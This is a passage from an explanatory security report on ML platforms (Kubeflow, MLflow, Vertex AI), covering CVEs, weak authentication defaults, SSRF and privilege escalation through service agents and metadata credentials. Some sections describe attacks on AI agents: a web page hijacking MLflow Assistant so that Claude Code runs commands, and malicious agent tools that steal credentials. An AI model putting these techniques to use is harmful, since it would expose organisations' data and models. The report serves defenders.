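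Without the identity layer, these two services still reject requests that have no identity header. But this also blocks legitimate users, and both services have a setting that turns the check off. Katib's setting is meant for running Katib without the rest of Kubeflow. If an installer turned off the check to get the Notebooks interface working, anyone who could reach the interface, including strangers if it was open to the internet, could start a notebook and run code with the permissions of the namespace's service account.

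Exposing the dashboard is less dangerous with the identity layer in place, since a stranger would see a login page. Administrators still need to consider who can get an account, because Kubeflow can be set to create a profile automatically for anyone who logs in. If the login system accepted public registrations, a stranger could get a namespace and start running code.

Network policies, which are firewall rules inside the cluster, can limit the damage from a mistake like this. Kubernetes normally lets programs connect to each other freely unless an administrator adds one. The auditors found none for Dex, oauth2-proxy or the gateway in a standard installation. They did not list Katib or Notebooks as lacking a policy, which suggests that those services had at least some restrictions.

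### Contributors who could take over other accounts

One flaw let an ordinary user impersonate others even with the full identity layer in place. Insinuator's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), on ERNW's blog, describes how Kubeflow let contributors (people allowed to work in a namespace) edit Istio's routing rules. Contributors needed this access only for traffic to their own programs, but a rule in one namespace could also apply to the shared gateway. A contributor could therefore redirect part of the dashboard's traffic to a program they controlled. The redirected requests contained users' login tokens, which the contributor could use to act as those users.

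The identity components worked correctly, but they passed a valid token to a gateway that the wrong people could reconfigure. A contractor with access to one minor project at the bank could have taken over the account of anyone on the fraud team who opened the dashboard, along with their data and jobs.

OSV's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.0. The flaw affected Kubeflow's official installation files, which had included the permission since at least September 2019. ERNW thought nine packaged versions, including those for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, were probably vulnerable too because they granted the same permission.

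Kubeflow removed contributors' permission to edit routing rules on March 8, 2025, the day after ERNW reported the flaw. ERNW didn't request a CVE until almost a year later. ERNW lists versions 1.9.1 and older as affected, while OSV lists everything before 26.03-rc.1. Since the fix dates from early 2025, OSV's range probably includes some installations that already have it. Administrators can tell whether an installation has the fix by checking whether contributors can still edit routing rules.

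A related weakness remained after this fix. Kubeflow serves notebooks from the same web address as the dashboard, so a script in a malicious notebook page can act as any colleague who opens it, as with ClearML's XSS flaw. ERNW explains that hiding the login cookie from notebooks would not stop this. Serving notebooks from a different address would separate them from the dashboard. Kubeflow's developers were still working on a fix when ERNW published the white paper.

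### Flaws in the pipeline service

The most severe published Kubeflow flaw is CVE-2026-54745, a server-side request forgery (SSRF) in the Pipelines web interface. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) scores it 10.0, the maximum. The interface included a proxy that forwarded requests to any address the user supplied and returned the reply. Requests to this proxy bypassed the authorization check, even when an administrator had turned authorization on.

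This flaw let attackers choose the type of request, its headers and its contents, whereas MLflow's webhook flaw gave them control over little more than the destination. Attackers could therefore more easily change data on internal services as well as read it, and they might have been able to steal credentials from a cloud metadata service even if it required session tokens. In a full Kubeflow installation, the gateway should still require outsiders to log in first, so the maximum score best fits installations that run Pipelines without the gateway.

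Version 2.17.0 of Pipelines fixed the flaw, which became public on August 28, 2026. Three months later, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) listed no reports of exploitation.

The auditors had found a different SSRF flaw in Pipelines a year earlier. A user with permission to create pipelines could give a web address for the job description, and the server fetched it without restricting the destination or checking redirects. They rated it moderate, partly because the attacker needed an account. They also found that Pipelines trusted file names from cloud storage when it downloaded a job's inputs, much as MLflow did in CVE-2023-6018. Someone who controlled the storage bucket could write files outside the download folder without a Kubeflow account.

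#### Jobs with too many permissions

Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform includes a version of Kubeflow Pipelines called Data Science Pipelines. In August 2026, Red Hat disclosed two flaws that let users run jobs with more privileges than they should have had.

In the first, a user could name the service account a job should run under, and the server did not check whether the user was allowed to use it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18620*, a restricted user could choose a more powerful account, read secrets and run commands inside other users' containers. Red Hat scores the flaw 7.1 and recommends limiting users to a short list of approved accounts, such as the default one.

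The second flaw came from an old job format, which the server still accepted without applying the security restrictions that developers had added for the newer one. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18621*, someone with editing rights in a namespace could use an old-format job to gain full control of the machine it ran on. This worked only where the namespace allowed containers with extra privileges, which Red Hat associates with software for managing GPUs, the chips that most large training jobs use. The severity score of 7.6 is based on only a minor effect on data integrity, which seems too low for control of a whole machine. Red Hat recommends enforcing Kubernetes' strictest security standard in these namespaces.

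The public records, including NVD's *CVE-2026-18620* (2026) and Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-18621* (2026), list corrected builds for OpenShift AI 3.3.

Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18608* and *CVE-2026-18949* describe components that had permissions across the whole cluster that they didn't need. The first is the program that manages Data Science Pipelines, and the second is the OpenShift AI dashboard. An attacker who had already taken over either component could have made themselves an administrator of the cluster, but neither flaw gives an outsider a way in.

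#### Kubeflow's own test system

Kubeflow's own test system has a similar problem, because it runs code that outsiders propose. The auditors rated two flaws there critical. In Pipelines, a contributor could hide a command in the name of a proposed change's branch, and the test system would run it. In Trainer, Kubeflow's tool for large training jobs, the tests ran outsiders' code with access to a secret that might have let an attacker take over the project's repository and then alter the software that other organisations install.

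### A shorter record than MLflow's

Kubeflow has far fewer published vulnerabilities than MLflow. CVELogic's *kubeflow CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* had four entries in June 2026, before the 10.0 flaw and Red Hat's flaws became public. JFrog counted 38 high or critical CVEs for MLflow in the two years to August 2024. One of the four Kubeflow entries was CVE-2024-9526, an XSS flaw in the page that displays pipelines.

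The gap in CVE counts is weak evidence of which platform is safer, because Kubeflow's count has left out known flaws. Two auditors found 14 security issues in Kubeflow in about two months, and rated three critical and seven moderate. Their report identifies the issues by its own numbers instead of CVE numbers. The routing flaw also had no CVE for more than a year after it was fixed.

It is also unclear how many of the audit's findings remain unfixed. The report, dated September 2025, describes one as fixed, one as resolved and the other 12 only as reported. CNCF (2026) gave Kubeflow "graduated" status, its highest maturity level, in August 2026. Completing an independent security audit was one of the steps toward that status, but the announcement doesn't mention whether Kubeflow's developers fixed what the auditors found.

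## Authentication: what is off by default, what was bypassed and what vendors have added

MLflow has had problems with all four parts of securing a shared tracker. An administrator has to decide who may connect to the server, usually with a firewall or a network setting. The server then has to establish who each caller is (authentication) and what that caller may do (authorization). Every function reachable over the network has to apply these checks.

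### An optional login

MLflow had no login of its own until 2023, when its developers added an optional mode that requires a username and password. In the documentation for version 3.3.2, they still called this mode experimental and warned that it might change without notice. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, from June 2026, no longer has that warning. But an administrator still has to install extra software, set a secret key and start the server with a particular option. Restarting the server without that option turns the login off, so a hurried restart could open the server to everyone.

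In September 2026, MLflow still accepted only local connections and required no login by default. Version 3.18.0, released that November, doesn't seem to have changed this, since Releasebot's copy of the release notes lists no breaking changes involving logins.

A standard MLflow server therefore controls only who may connect, and a team removes that control when it shares the server. Teams routinely do this because a server in a Docker container or on Kubernetes typically has to accept connections from other addresses. At start-up, MLflow prints instructions for sharing the server, which cover the host names and websites it should accept but not how to turn on the login.

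Even an imperfect login makes some attacks harder. For example, CVE-2026-4035, the gateway flaw, let attackers send the server's environment variables to an address of their choice. According to GitLab, they needed an account to do this if the login was on, but not on a default server.

### Why a host name check is not a login

MLflow 3.5.0 added a layer of checks, called "security middleware", that is on by default. It is meant to stop malicious web pages from reaching MLflow through a data scientist's browser. An administrator could easily mistake it for a login.

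The security company Contrast Security showed that outsiders can reach a server that accepts only local connections, which many developers believe is impossible. A browser on the same machine can connect to the server, and a web page can make the browser send requests. In the company's example, a data scientist visits a malicious page, and MLflow then uploads the results of the next training run to a storage bucket. The attacker gets the model and the data used to train it.

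Browsers normally stop a page from reading replies from a different site, but an attacker can get around this with DNS rebinding. The attacker's domain name leads first to the malicious page and then to the victim's own machine, where MLflow is running. Because the name is the same, the browser treats MLflow as part of the attacker's site and lets the page read its replies. GitLab reports that this worked on MLflow versions up to 3.4.0 and let a malicious page read, change and delete experiments. DNS rebinding could also get past MLflow's webhook guard.

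The new layer checks two headers that browsers attach to requests. The Host header contains the name the browser was trying to reach. In a rebinding attack this is still the attacker's domain, so MLflow can reject the request. The Origin header identifies the site whose page sent the request. According to MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure*, the default settings accept requests addressed to the local machine or a private network address, and requests from pages on the local machine. The layer also stops other sites from embedding MLflow in their pages, where they could trick a user into clicking something.

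None of this establishes who the caller is. Web pages can't change these two headers, but anyone who writes their own program can set them to anything. An intruder on the bank's office network wouldn't need to forge them if the fraud team had opened its server to the network with the default host settings. The intruder could connect to the server's private address, pass the check and have the same access as the team.

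The layer is also unavailable on servers that use Gunicorn or Waitress, two alternatives to MLflow's default web server software.

#### The flaw in MLflow Assistant

CVE-2026-2611 was a more serious version of the same attack. MLflow Assistant, an AI helper, can pass work to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on the user's own machine. The Assistant was supposed to accept requests only from that machine, but version 3.9.0 did not properly check which website had triggered a request. A malicious page could use a visitor's browser to change the Assistant's settings, give the agent full access and make it run commands.

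EIP's *Improper Origin Validation in mlflow/mlflow* (2026), an entry on an exploit-tracking site, scores the flaw 9.6 and lists 3.10.0 as the fixed version. MLflow had been checking origins since 3.5.0, but the published descriptions don't explain why that didn't protect the Assistant.

MLflow's developers restricted access to the Assistant further in version 3.18.0, which rejects requests forwarded by another server. They probably did this because a reverse proxy on the same machine makes every outside request look local. MLflow recommends using a reverse proxy to add a login, so an administrator could have caused this problem by following its advice.

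### A password anyone could look up

When an administrator first turns on authentication, MLflow creates an administrator account with a username and password that appear in its public documentation and source code. Until someone changes the password, anyone who knows them can log in with unrestricted access.

In April 2025, Peter Girnus of Zero Day Initiative reported that MLflow's password rules were too weak, and Zero Day Initiative (2025) published the flaw that October. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-11200*, the developers responded by raising the minimum length from four characters to 12 and changing the default administrator password from "password" to "password1234". The current default meets the new minimum, but it is as easy to look up as the old one.

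Girnus reported the default password less than two weeks after that flaw became public, and it was assigned CVE-2026-2635 in February 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *MLflow Use of Default Password Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2026) links to a change that supposedly fixed it. The link is probably a mistake, because MLflow's release notes describe that change as a fix for path traversal, and the documentation still listed the same password in June.

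If so, GitLab's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) repeats the mistake. It cites the same change and gives 3.8.0rc0, a test release, as the fixed version, so a scanner that relies on this entry could miss the default password on newer servers. OSV's *CVE-2026-2635* (2026) lists only version 3.4.0 as affected. The most accurate entry seems to be Snyk's *Use of Default Credentials Affecting mlflow package, versions [2.3.2,]* (2026), which lists every version from 2.3.2 onwards and no published fix. GitLab scores the severity at 9.8 and OSV at 7.3.

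MLflow's maintainers don't accept that the default password is a remote vulnerability. In *The Password Was “password1234”. It Was Shipped That Way on Purpose*, Gopinath (2026) describes reporting the same problem to them in April 2026, along with eight others. The maintainers replied that a server is exposed only if its administrator turns on the login and then ignores the instructions for setting a different password. Gopinath objected that this confuses what the administrator must do with what the attacker needs.

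Gopinath's argument about the score is stronger, because CVSS measures the access an attacker needs beforehand, and here an attacker needs none. The maintainers are right that a careful administrator is not at risk, but someone who turns on a login to protect the server can still leave it unprotected by forgetting a single step.

MLflow's maintainers agreed to add a start-up warning for servers that still have the default password, and Gopinath reports that it went into version 3.12.0. The warning helps only if somebody reads the server's log. MLflow could instead create a random password for each installation, or refuse to start until the administrator chooses one. HPE's *Defining RBACs on MLflow Experiments* explains that the version of MLflow in HPE's analytics software disables the default administrator because the password is in open source code.

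MLflow doesn't limit login attempts, so an attacker can keep guessing a user's password. Users can also save their password in a file for the client library, but the file stores it unencrypted.

### Functions that skipped the login

CVE-2026-2652 affected servers whose administrators had turned on the login. Part of the server never asked for a password.

MLflow uses Flask for its older functions and FastAPI for newer ones. Both are web frameworks, libraries that match each incoming request to the code that handles it. CrowdSec explains that the FastAPI side chose a permission rule based on the address in the request. It had rules for the gateway but not for its other functions, and it let through any request without a matching rule.

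An administrator would have had little reason to suspect this, because the browser asked for a password and the older functions did require one. But anyone who could reach the server could list, submit and cancel background jobs, and read their results. They could also add false traces. A trace records what an AI application did in response to a request. Teams use traces to judge whether an application works properly, so an outsider could have made a faulty one look sound.

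CrowdSec argues that this was worse for administrators than having no login. That overstates the technical problem, because the login still protected experiments and models. The argument is stronger when applied to behaviour, because an administrator who trusted the login might have exposed a server they would otherwise have kept private.

Rejecting any request that had no matching rule would have been safer. If a developer then forgot to write a rule for a new function, users would quickly complain that the function didn't work. MLflow allowed such requests, so a missing rule caused no visible problem and nobody had a reason to look for it.

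CVE-2026-0545 covers the same job functions as CVE-2026-2652 but scores 9.1 rather than 8.6 because its score accounts for what the jobs could do. According to GitLab, an outsider could run jobs without logging in if the administrator had enabled job execution and approved at least one job function. If an approved function was powerful enough, the outsider might be able to run code. The exposure is narrower than on an open pipeline server because only approved functions can run. Version 3.18.0 goes further and requires administrator rights to submit a job through the general job function.

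According to CrowdSec, version 3.10.0 fixed CVE-2026-2652 in February 2026. The description in OSV's *GHSA-75cm-x2w3-8mgf* (2026) also gives 3.10.0 as the fixed version, but the same entry's list of affected versions includes 3.10.0 and 3.10.1. Upgrading to 3.11.0 or later avoids the flaw whichever is right.

#### The attacks CrowdSec recorded

CrowdSec released a rule for detecting attempts to exploit CVE-2026-2652 on June 24, 2026, and recorded the first attempt on July 20. By its August report, it had logged 352 signs of attempted exploitation from 129 IP addresses over 17 days, or about 21 a day. The busiest day, with 67, came at the end of the period, so the attacks may have been increasing.

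The first recorded attempt came five months after the fix, much longer than attackers took with the webhook flaw. A team that updated MLflow at any point in the spring would have been safe from the attempts CrowdSec saw. But the CVE entry had been public for almost six weeks before CrowdSec released its rule, so the company could have missed attacks then.

One attacker can rent many machines, so the number of addresses may overstate the number of attackers. CrowdSec thinks most of the traffic came from rented cloud servers, with the largest shares in the Netherlands and Singapore. The figures cover attempts, and CrowdSec doesn't report how many succeeded.

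CrowdSec classified 79% of the attempts as aimed at taking over infrastructure, 17% as preparation for ransomware and 5% as data theft, but it doesn't explain how. The public test for the flaw only requests a list of jobs from the server, which reveals little about what the sender planned to do. The figures on targets are easier to interpret. CrowdSec found that 34% of targets were small offices, and it concluded that many of the servers had been set up for a project without much protection.

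### What logged-in users could reach

When authentication is enabled, MLflow checks whether each user has the permissions a function requires, but by default every user can read everything. If a bank gave a marketing analyst an account, the analyst could see the fraud team's experiments and models until an administrator changed the default.

The same permission also covers tasks that a team might want to assign to different people. According to MLflow's documentation from June 2026, anyone with editing rights to a model can both register a new version and move the model's alias. A data scientist allowed to add versions of the bank's fraud model could therefore also choose which one ran in production.

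GitLab describes a flaw in MLflow's functions for traces and assessments, which are scores or comments that people attach to a trace. MLflow checked that the caller had an account but not what the account was allowed to do, so even a user with "no permissions" on an experiment could read information about its traces and add assessments. If the bank used MLflow to monitor a customer service assistant, that information might include details of customers' requests.

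MLflow's developers have since made permissions much more detailed. Before version 3.13.0 introduced roles and an interface for managing them, an administrator had to give each user access to each experiment or model separately. With roles, the bank could define a role for fraud analysts once and assign it to each new team member. MLflow also lets several teams share a server with their work in separate workspaces. Version 3.17.0, from October 2026, added explicit denials, so an administrator can let a reviewer read an experiment but not its traces. All these features require the login to be turned on.

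More detailed permissions also give developers more checks to get right. Version 3.18.0 fixed many permission errors, according to Releasebot's copy of the notes. Several of these errors look like the path traversal flaws, in which MLflow checked one value and used another. For example, when a user uploaded a file, MLflow could check permission for one run ID and save the file under a different one. Another fix makes MLflow ignore single dots in a file's path when deciding whether a user may open the file.

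The notes don't mention whether anyone had exploited these errors. The number fixed at once suggests that the developers were looking for them systematically. Without these fixes, a login on an older version protects less than its users probably assume.

### How the products compare

Single sign-on lets people log in with their company account instead of a separate password. Its main security benefit is that when someone leaves, closing that one account ends their access to every connected system.

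| Product | Login by default | Per-project permissions | Single sign-on | Needs a paid edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | No | Yes, with the login on | Through a plugin or reverse proxy | Nothing |
| ClearML (self-hosted) | No, until an administrator sets up users | Enterprise edition | Enterprise edition | Per-project permissions and single sign-on |
| Kubeflow | Yes, in the full installation | Yes, by profile | Through Dex | Nothing |
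| Weights & Biases (self-hosted) | Yes | Yes | With a suitable licence | Company use and single sign-on |

The entries for paid editions are the most likely to go out of date, because vendors often move features between plans.

MLflow includes nearly everything in the table for free, but the administrator has to assemble it. MLflow's *SSO (Single Sign-On)* describes two options, a reverse proxy or a plugin that connects MLflow to the company's accounts. MLflow's *Custom Authentication* notes that such plugins can come from third parties, so a team that uses one also has to track the plugin's security updates.

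ClearML reserves its more advanced access controls for a commercial product. A team that uses the free server can set up passwords but can't limit a colleague to one project, so the free server is a poor choice for separating teams that shouldn't see each other's data. Administrators have to check the file server's login separately.

Kubeflow's full installation requires a login by default, but someone who installs only Pipelines or Notebooks may not get one. The full installation has come with a published test account that whoever installs it has to replace, as with MLflow's default administrator account.

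Self-hosted W&B is the only one of the four designed from the start as a commercial service with user accounts, so a completely open server is less likely. However, the Weave flaw could let someone with an ordinary account obtain an administrator's key.

### When an open default makes sense

A login adds little protection to MLflow on a laptop that only one person uses. Anyone who can connect to MLflow locally has normally logged in to the laptop and can read MLflow's files from the disk. A password would also be a nuisance to someone trying the software for the first time. The main remaining danger is a malicious web page, which the host and origin checks are meant to stop.

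The argument is weaker for a machine with several users, such as a university's shared GPU server, because anyone with an account on that machine can connect locally. A student could open another student's experiments through MLflow even if the files themselves were private.

Having no login by default doesn't work for a team's server. The fraud team would start with the same default as a person with a laptop, then change one setting so that colleagues could connect. Nothing would force the team to add a login at that point. The maintainers' documentation does recommend a reverse proxy or a private network, but a similar warning did not keep Ray servers off the internet.

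MLflow could leave authentication off by default for local use and require a login whenever the server accepts connections from other machines. Teams that already have a reverse proxy could turn the requirement off with an explicit setting. The change would break some automated installations until somebody added that setting. MLflow would first have to replace its published administrator password, since a required login would keep out very few attackers if anyone could look up the password.

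## Privilege escalation in managed cloud platforms

Managed cloud platforms avoid many of the problems with MLflow's logins because the provider runs the machines, installs the updates and makes everyone log in. But the platform still has to run its customers' code, and it often does so under an identity with more permissions than the person who submitted the code. Someone with a limited account can gain those permissions by controlling the code or the machine that runs it, which is called privilege escalation.

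The evidence here is mostly about Google. Two security companies published three studies of Vertex AI, Google's machine learning platform, between November 2024 and March 2026. The studies did not cover Amazon's or Microsoft's platforms, so they don't show which cloud is safest. (Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, but the researchers used the older name.)

### Whose permissions a job uses

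Suppose the bank moves its fraud work to Vertex AI and keeps everything in one project, Google Cloud's unit for grouping a customer's data, machines and permissions. An analyst submits a training job and logs off. The job still has to read the payments data and save the model, so Vertex AI gives it its own identity. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM*, what the job can reach depends on that identity's permissions, not the analyst's.

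By default, the identity is a service agent, which Google creates and manages to let its services act in a customer's project. Google gives each service agent a predefined role. Custom training jobs, which run code the customer supplies, use one called the Custom Code Service Agent. Its role lets it read, change and delete files in the project's storage buckets, and read and change tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Google can't know in advance which bucket or table a job will need, so with a narrower default, many customers would have to set up permissions before running their first job.

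Even if the analyst has no permission to open the payments table, the job code they write can read it because the service agent can. The code can also request the service agent's credentials from the metadata service and send them to another machine, where the analyst can use them until they expire. This is an example of a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone who doesn't have them.

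On Vertex AI, a user who names a different account for a job to run under must have permission to "act as" that account, according to Google's definition of a job request, which the code site Rust Digger reproduces. If the user leaves the field blank, the job runs as the Custom Code Service Agent, and the definition mentions no similar check. Users could get a powerful account this way. In Red Hat's pipeline software, they could get one by naming it, because the software did not check whether they were allowed to use it.

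### ModeLeak: from a training job to all the project's data

*ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes two ways to gain permissions in Vertex AI.

For the first attack, the researchers needed only permission to create custom jobs. They submitted a job with their own container image, which gave them remote control of the machine it ran on. They were operating as the Custom Code Service Agent and obtained its credentials. They could then list every service account in the project, access all its BigQuery tables, and read, write, create and delete storage buckets.

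The researchers also reached some of Google's own files. Vertex AI runs jobs in a "tenant project", which Google manages on the customer's behalf. The researchers used a set-up script on the machine there to find Google's private collections of container images, and downloaded images that their original account couldn't open. They could not determine how much this access exposed.

### ModeLeak: a model that could copy the others

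In the second attack, the attacker publishes a malicious model on a public site and waits for a data scientist to import and deploy it, so the attacker doesn't need an account in the victim's project. Unit 42 simulated this in its own test project by exporting a model, changing its container image, reimporting it and deploying it.

The model's code ran under an account with read-only permissions. The researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed, but they could still copy a great deal:

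1. They listed the Kubernetes clusters in the tenant project and found three.
2. They obtained credentials for the clusters, which let them see other models the project had deployed.
3. They downloaded the container images for those models, including ones in a different cluster.
4. They listed the tenant project's storage buckets, found the files of every deployed model and copied them.

The buckets also contained adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Google's console had disabled the export button for fine-tuned language models, so the attack bypassed a restriction that applied even to the models' owners. An adapter works only with the base model it was trained on, so its value to a thief depends partly on whether the thief can also use that model.

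All the stolen models belonged to the project where the researchers had deployed the malicious one, so the attack doesn't show that one customer could steal another's models. But sharing a project is risky. If the bank's marketing team had deployed a malicious model for sorting customer comments, that model could have copied the fraud team's models.

#### What Google fixed

Unit 42 reported that Google had fixed "these specific issues", and the trade publication SC Media also described both flaws as fixed, but neither explained what Google had changed.

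The fix for custom jobs seems to have been narrow. Google may have closed off its private container images while leaving the customer's own data as accessible as before. Google Cloud's current documentation still lists broad storage and BigQuery permissions for the Custom Code Service Agent. It describes the permission to create custom jobs as "highly privileged" because it "effectively grants editor-level access" to those services. An older Chinese edition, *使用 IAM 进行 Vertex AI 访问权限控制*, has no such warning, so Google probably added it later.

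There is more evidence that deployed models get narrow permissions by default. Google Cloud states that the default account can read the files of the model it serves, and tells developers not to rely on it having any other permissions. This guidance is not a security guarantee, but it describes much less access than the researchers had.

### From viewer to full control of a Ray cluster

Vertex AI also offers managed Ray clusters. In *Double Agent*, a January report for the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) describe how a user with read-only access could take control of a cluster.

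The user needed two permissions, to list clusters and to view their details. Both are part of the Vertex AI Viewer role, which administrators give to people who should see a project's machine learning work but not change it. In Google's web console, such a user saw a link to an interactive shell on the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. Clicking it let the user run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. The user could then request credentials for the Custom Code Service Agent from the metadata service. Unit 42 had taken over the same identity in 2024.

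The credentials did not give the user every permission in the service agent's role, because Google also limits each access token by "scope", the set of services it can be used with. The role includes permission to create credentials for other accounts, which could have let an attacker gain more access, but the token's scope blocked this. An attacker could still use the token to read and write storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data. An auditor at the bank with a read-only account could therefore have altered the payments records if the project had a Ray cluster.

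Google's version of Ray required a login, which open source Ray does not by default, but almost any account with access to the project's Vertex AI resources was enough.

#### Changing an agent's tools

Shparaga and Hasson found a second route through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs agents. An agent is a language model that can use tools, which are pieces of code that look things up or carry out tasks.

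This attack required permission to update an existing agent. The researchers hid code in a currency conversion tool, and it ran when a request caused the agent to use the tool. They needed no storage permissions, because Agent Engine accepted the new code from a public bucket in any Google Cloud account. They then obtained credentials for a different identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, from the agent's machine. These credentials let an attacker read users' chats with agents, the agents' stored memories and the files in the project's buckets.

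Google told the researchers that both services were "working as intended", though it forwarded the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. Google Cloud's Viewer role still includes both cluster permissions, but the attack may no longer work, because Google could have restricted the shell in some other way. A team with a Ray cluster can check by logging in with a viewer account and looking for the link.

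### Agents that could read every bucket

Two months later, Unit 42's *Double Agents* reported a similar problem with Agent Engine. The researchers deployed a new agent instead of changing an existing one. They gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service and included them in the agent's reply. The credentials again belonged to the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, and they let the researchers read all the data in the project's storage buckets.

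Someone with permission to deploy agents could do this deliberately. Unit 42 was also concerned about developers who deploy ready-made agents that strangers have shared online. If one of these agents contained a malicious tool, the developer would unknowingly give the stranger access to the company's files, much as with the malicious model in ModeLeak.

The credentials also gave access to private Google repositories holding the container images that Agent Engine is built from. With them, Unit 42 could also read some deployment files in the tenant project. One contained the name of a restricted Google bucket, which the researchers tried and failed to open. Another was a pickle file containing the agent's code. Unit 42 warned that someone who altered this file might be able to run code in the agent, but did not test this.

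The token's scopes were much broader than those on the Ray cluster and covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. The token alone did not let the agent read anyone's email, because the agent also needed permission to use those services, which Google doesn't grant by default. But customers couldn't narrow the scopes, so only the missing permission protected them.

Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses and how. It also recommended that customers replace the default service agent with a service account of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs. Google confirmed to the researchers that the service agent could not alter production container images. An attacker who could change those images might have reached other customers.

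Google has since changed how developers deploy agents, and Unit 42 says its test code may no longer work. But the underlying permission seems to remain. Google Cloud now states that permission to create an agent "implies read access" to the project's stored files through the service agent.

### How Google's responses compare

| Finding | What the attacker needed | What they could reach | Google's response |
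|---|---|---|---|
| Custom job, Unit 42, November 2024 | Permission to create jobs | All buckets and BigQuery tables | Fixed, without published details |
| Malicious model, Unit 42, November 2024 | A victim who deploys the model | All deployed models in the project | Fixed, without published details |
| Ray cluster, Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Read-only viewer role | Buckets, logs and BigQuery data | "Working as intended" |
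| Updated agent, Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026 | Permission to update agents | Chats, memories and files in buckets | "Working as intended" |
| New agent, Unit 42, March 2026 | Permission to deploy agents | Files in buckets and some private Google images | Revised documentation and advice to use a custom account |

Google's responses don't match the severity of the findings. The Ray attack needed only a read-only account and let the attacker read and change data, yet Google called the behaviour intended. The March 2026 attack was in some ways narrower, because the attacker could only read the customer's files, but Google rewrote its documentation in response. Whether an attack reached Google's own systems doesn't explain the responses either, since both the custom job and the new agent exposed private Google images. Most of what is known about these responses comes from the researchers,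 who may have left out part of Google's reasoning.

### Whether a broad default is a vulnerability

Broad permissions can reasonably be seen as a design choice, because Google uses the project as the main boundary between groups of users. For most Vertex AI resources, administrators can't set access for individual items, and any authorised user in the project can change or delete a model that another user registered. On this view, someone who can run code in a project is already a trusted member of it, like someone who can submit jobs to a pipeline server. Customers who want tighter limits can supply their own accounts or split their work between projects. The attacks also required either an account in the project or a victim who deployed something malicious.

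The counterargument is that administrators grant limited permissions because they expect the limits to hold. If the bank let an analyst run training jobs but not open the payments table, its administrator would have little reason to think the analyst could still read the table. Service agents are also easy to overlook, because Google's console hides the roles Google has granted them unless an administrator ticks a box. Google's "act as" rule already requires users to have permission to choose a job's identity. It makes little sense to enforce that rule for a weak account the customer has created but not for the much more powerful default.

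Google's warning about custom jobs weakens this objection, but only for administrators who read it. The warning is in the description of a role that only service agents should have, so an administrator choosing a role for an analyst might never see it.

The objection is strongest for the Ray cluster, because the Viewer role is supposed to let people look at resources, and a root shell that can change data goes far beyond that. With custom jobs, permission to create a job is clearly permission to run code, so the only dispute is how much that code should be able to reach. In JFrog's terms, the default permissions for custom jobs are closer to an inherent vulnerability, while the Ray shell looks like an implementation vulnerability, in which Google failed to check for a suitable permission.

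Whichever label is right, customers can't patch a service that Google runs. If Google leaves the behaviour as it is, customers have to change their own settings.

### Narrower identities

The most direct change is to give each job or agent a service account that can reach only what it needs. The bank could create one for the training job whose only permissions are to read the payments table and write to the model bucket. An attacker who took over the job would get only those permissions.

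Google Cloud allows at most 20 custom accounts per project in each region for each service, which may be too few for a large team that wants one for every job. Batch inference, in which a model processes many records at once, uses the service agent to reach storage and BigQuery even if the customer has supplied a custom account.

A custom account protects only the jobs that use it. An analyst who wanted the service agent's permissions could presumably submit a separate job and leave the account field blank. The bank would also need to restrict who can create jobs and agents. It could reduce the service agent's permissions too, but this might break jobs that depend on them.

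Google has developed a more secure option, described in Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*, that gives each agent its own identity. By default, the agent can use models and reach its own logs, sessions and memories, and an administrator has to grant anything else, such as access to a storage bucket. Google also ties the agent's tokens to the environment it runs in and rejects them elsewhere, so an attacker could no longer use a copied token on their own machine, as the researchers did, unless the customer had turned this protection off.

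Tying the token to its environment doesn't stop malicious code inside the agent from using the agent's permissions there. If the bank gave its customer service agent access to every bucket, a malicious tool could still read the files and send them out. The narrow default permissions therefore matter at least as much as the protection against stolen tokens.

Google made Agent Identity generally available in 2026, according to the late July report *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026). Developers have to select it when they create an agent. Otherwise, the agent uses a service agent or service account as before. Google Cloud's list of supported services does not include custom training jobs or Ray clusters, where attackers could change data as well as read it.

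Separate projects give some protection against all these attacks, because a service agent's default permissions apply only to its own project. The bank could keep its payments data in one project and let people experiment in another, then give a single custom account access to the data. Unit 42 recommends a similar separation between test and production environments, so that a team can check a model from a public site before running it in the same environment as valuable ones. Separation adds projects to manage, but it still works if an administrator forgets about the service agents.

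## What an intruder can take: credentials, datasets and model weights

What an intruder can take from an unpatched MLflow tracking server depends mostly on what the server has permission to reach. One company might lose a few plots, while another running the same version might lose its customers' records and its best models.

Suppose an intruder takes over the fraud team's tracking server, which runs on an Amazon machine and saves models in a storage bucket. The intruder could try to reach five kinds of asset, and a different permission protects each one.

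| Asset | What it may contain | What decides whether the intruder gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The server's files | Settings, passwords, SSH keys, cloud keys | Which files the account running MLflow can read |
| The database of runs | Training settings, results, model locations, traces | What the server's database account may read |
| The server's cloud identity | Temporary credentials | Whether the intruder can reach the metadata service |
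| The artifact store | Models, datasets, plots | What the server's cloud role may do in the bucket |
| Connected data stores | Payments tables, other teams' buckets | What else that role, or a stolen password, allows |

### From the server to the data behind it

An intruder who controls MLflow can read any file that MLflow's account on the machine can read, which is every file if MLflow runs as root. These files may include cloud keys. Constantin reports in *Protect AI Discovers AI Zero Day in Popular MLOps System* that seven in ten of the publicly exposed MLflow servers Protect AI reviewed in 2023 used Amazon's S3 storage. Constantin thought such servers probably had Amazon credentials in a file on the disk.

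If the bank's server uses a role instead, the intruder won't find a permanent key but can still get temporary credentials from the metadata service.

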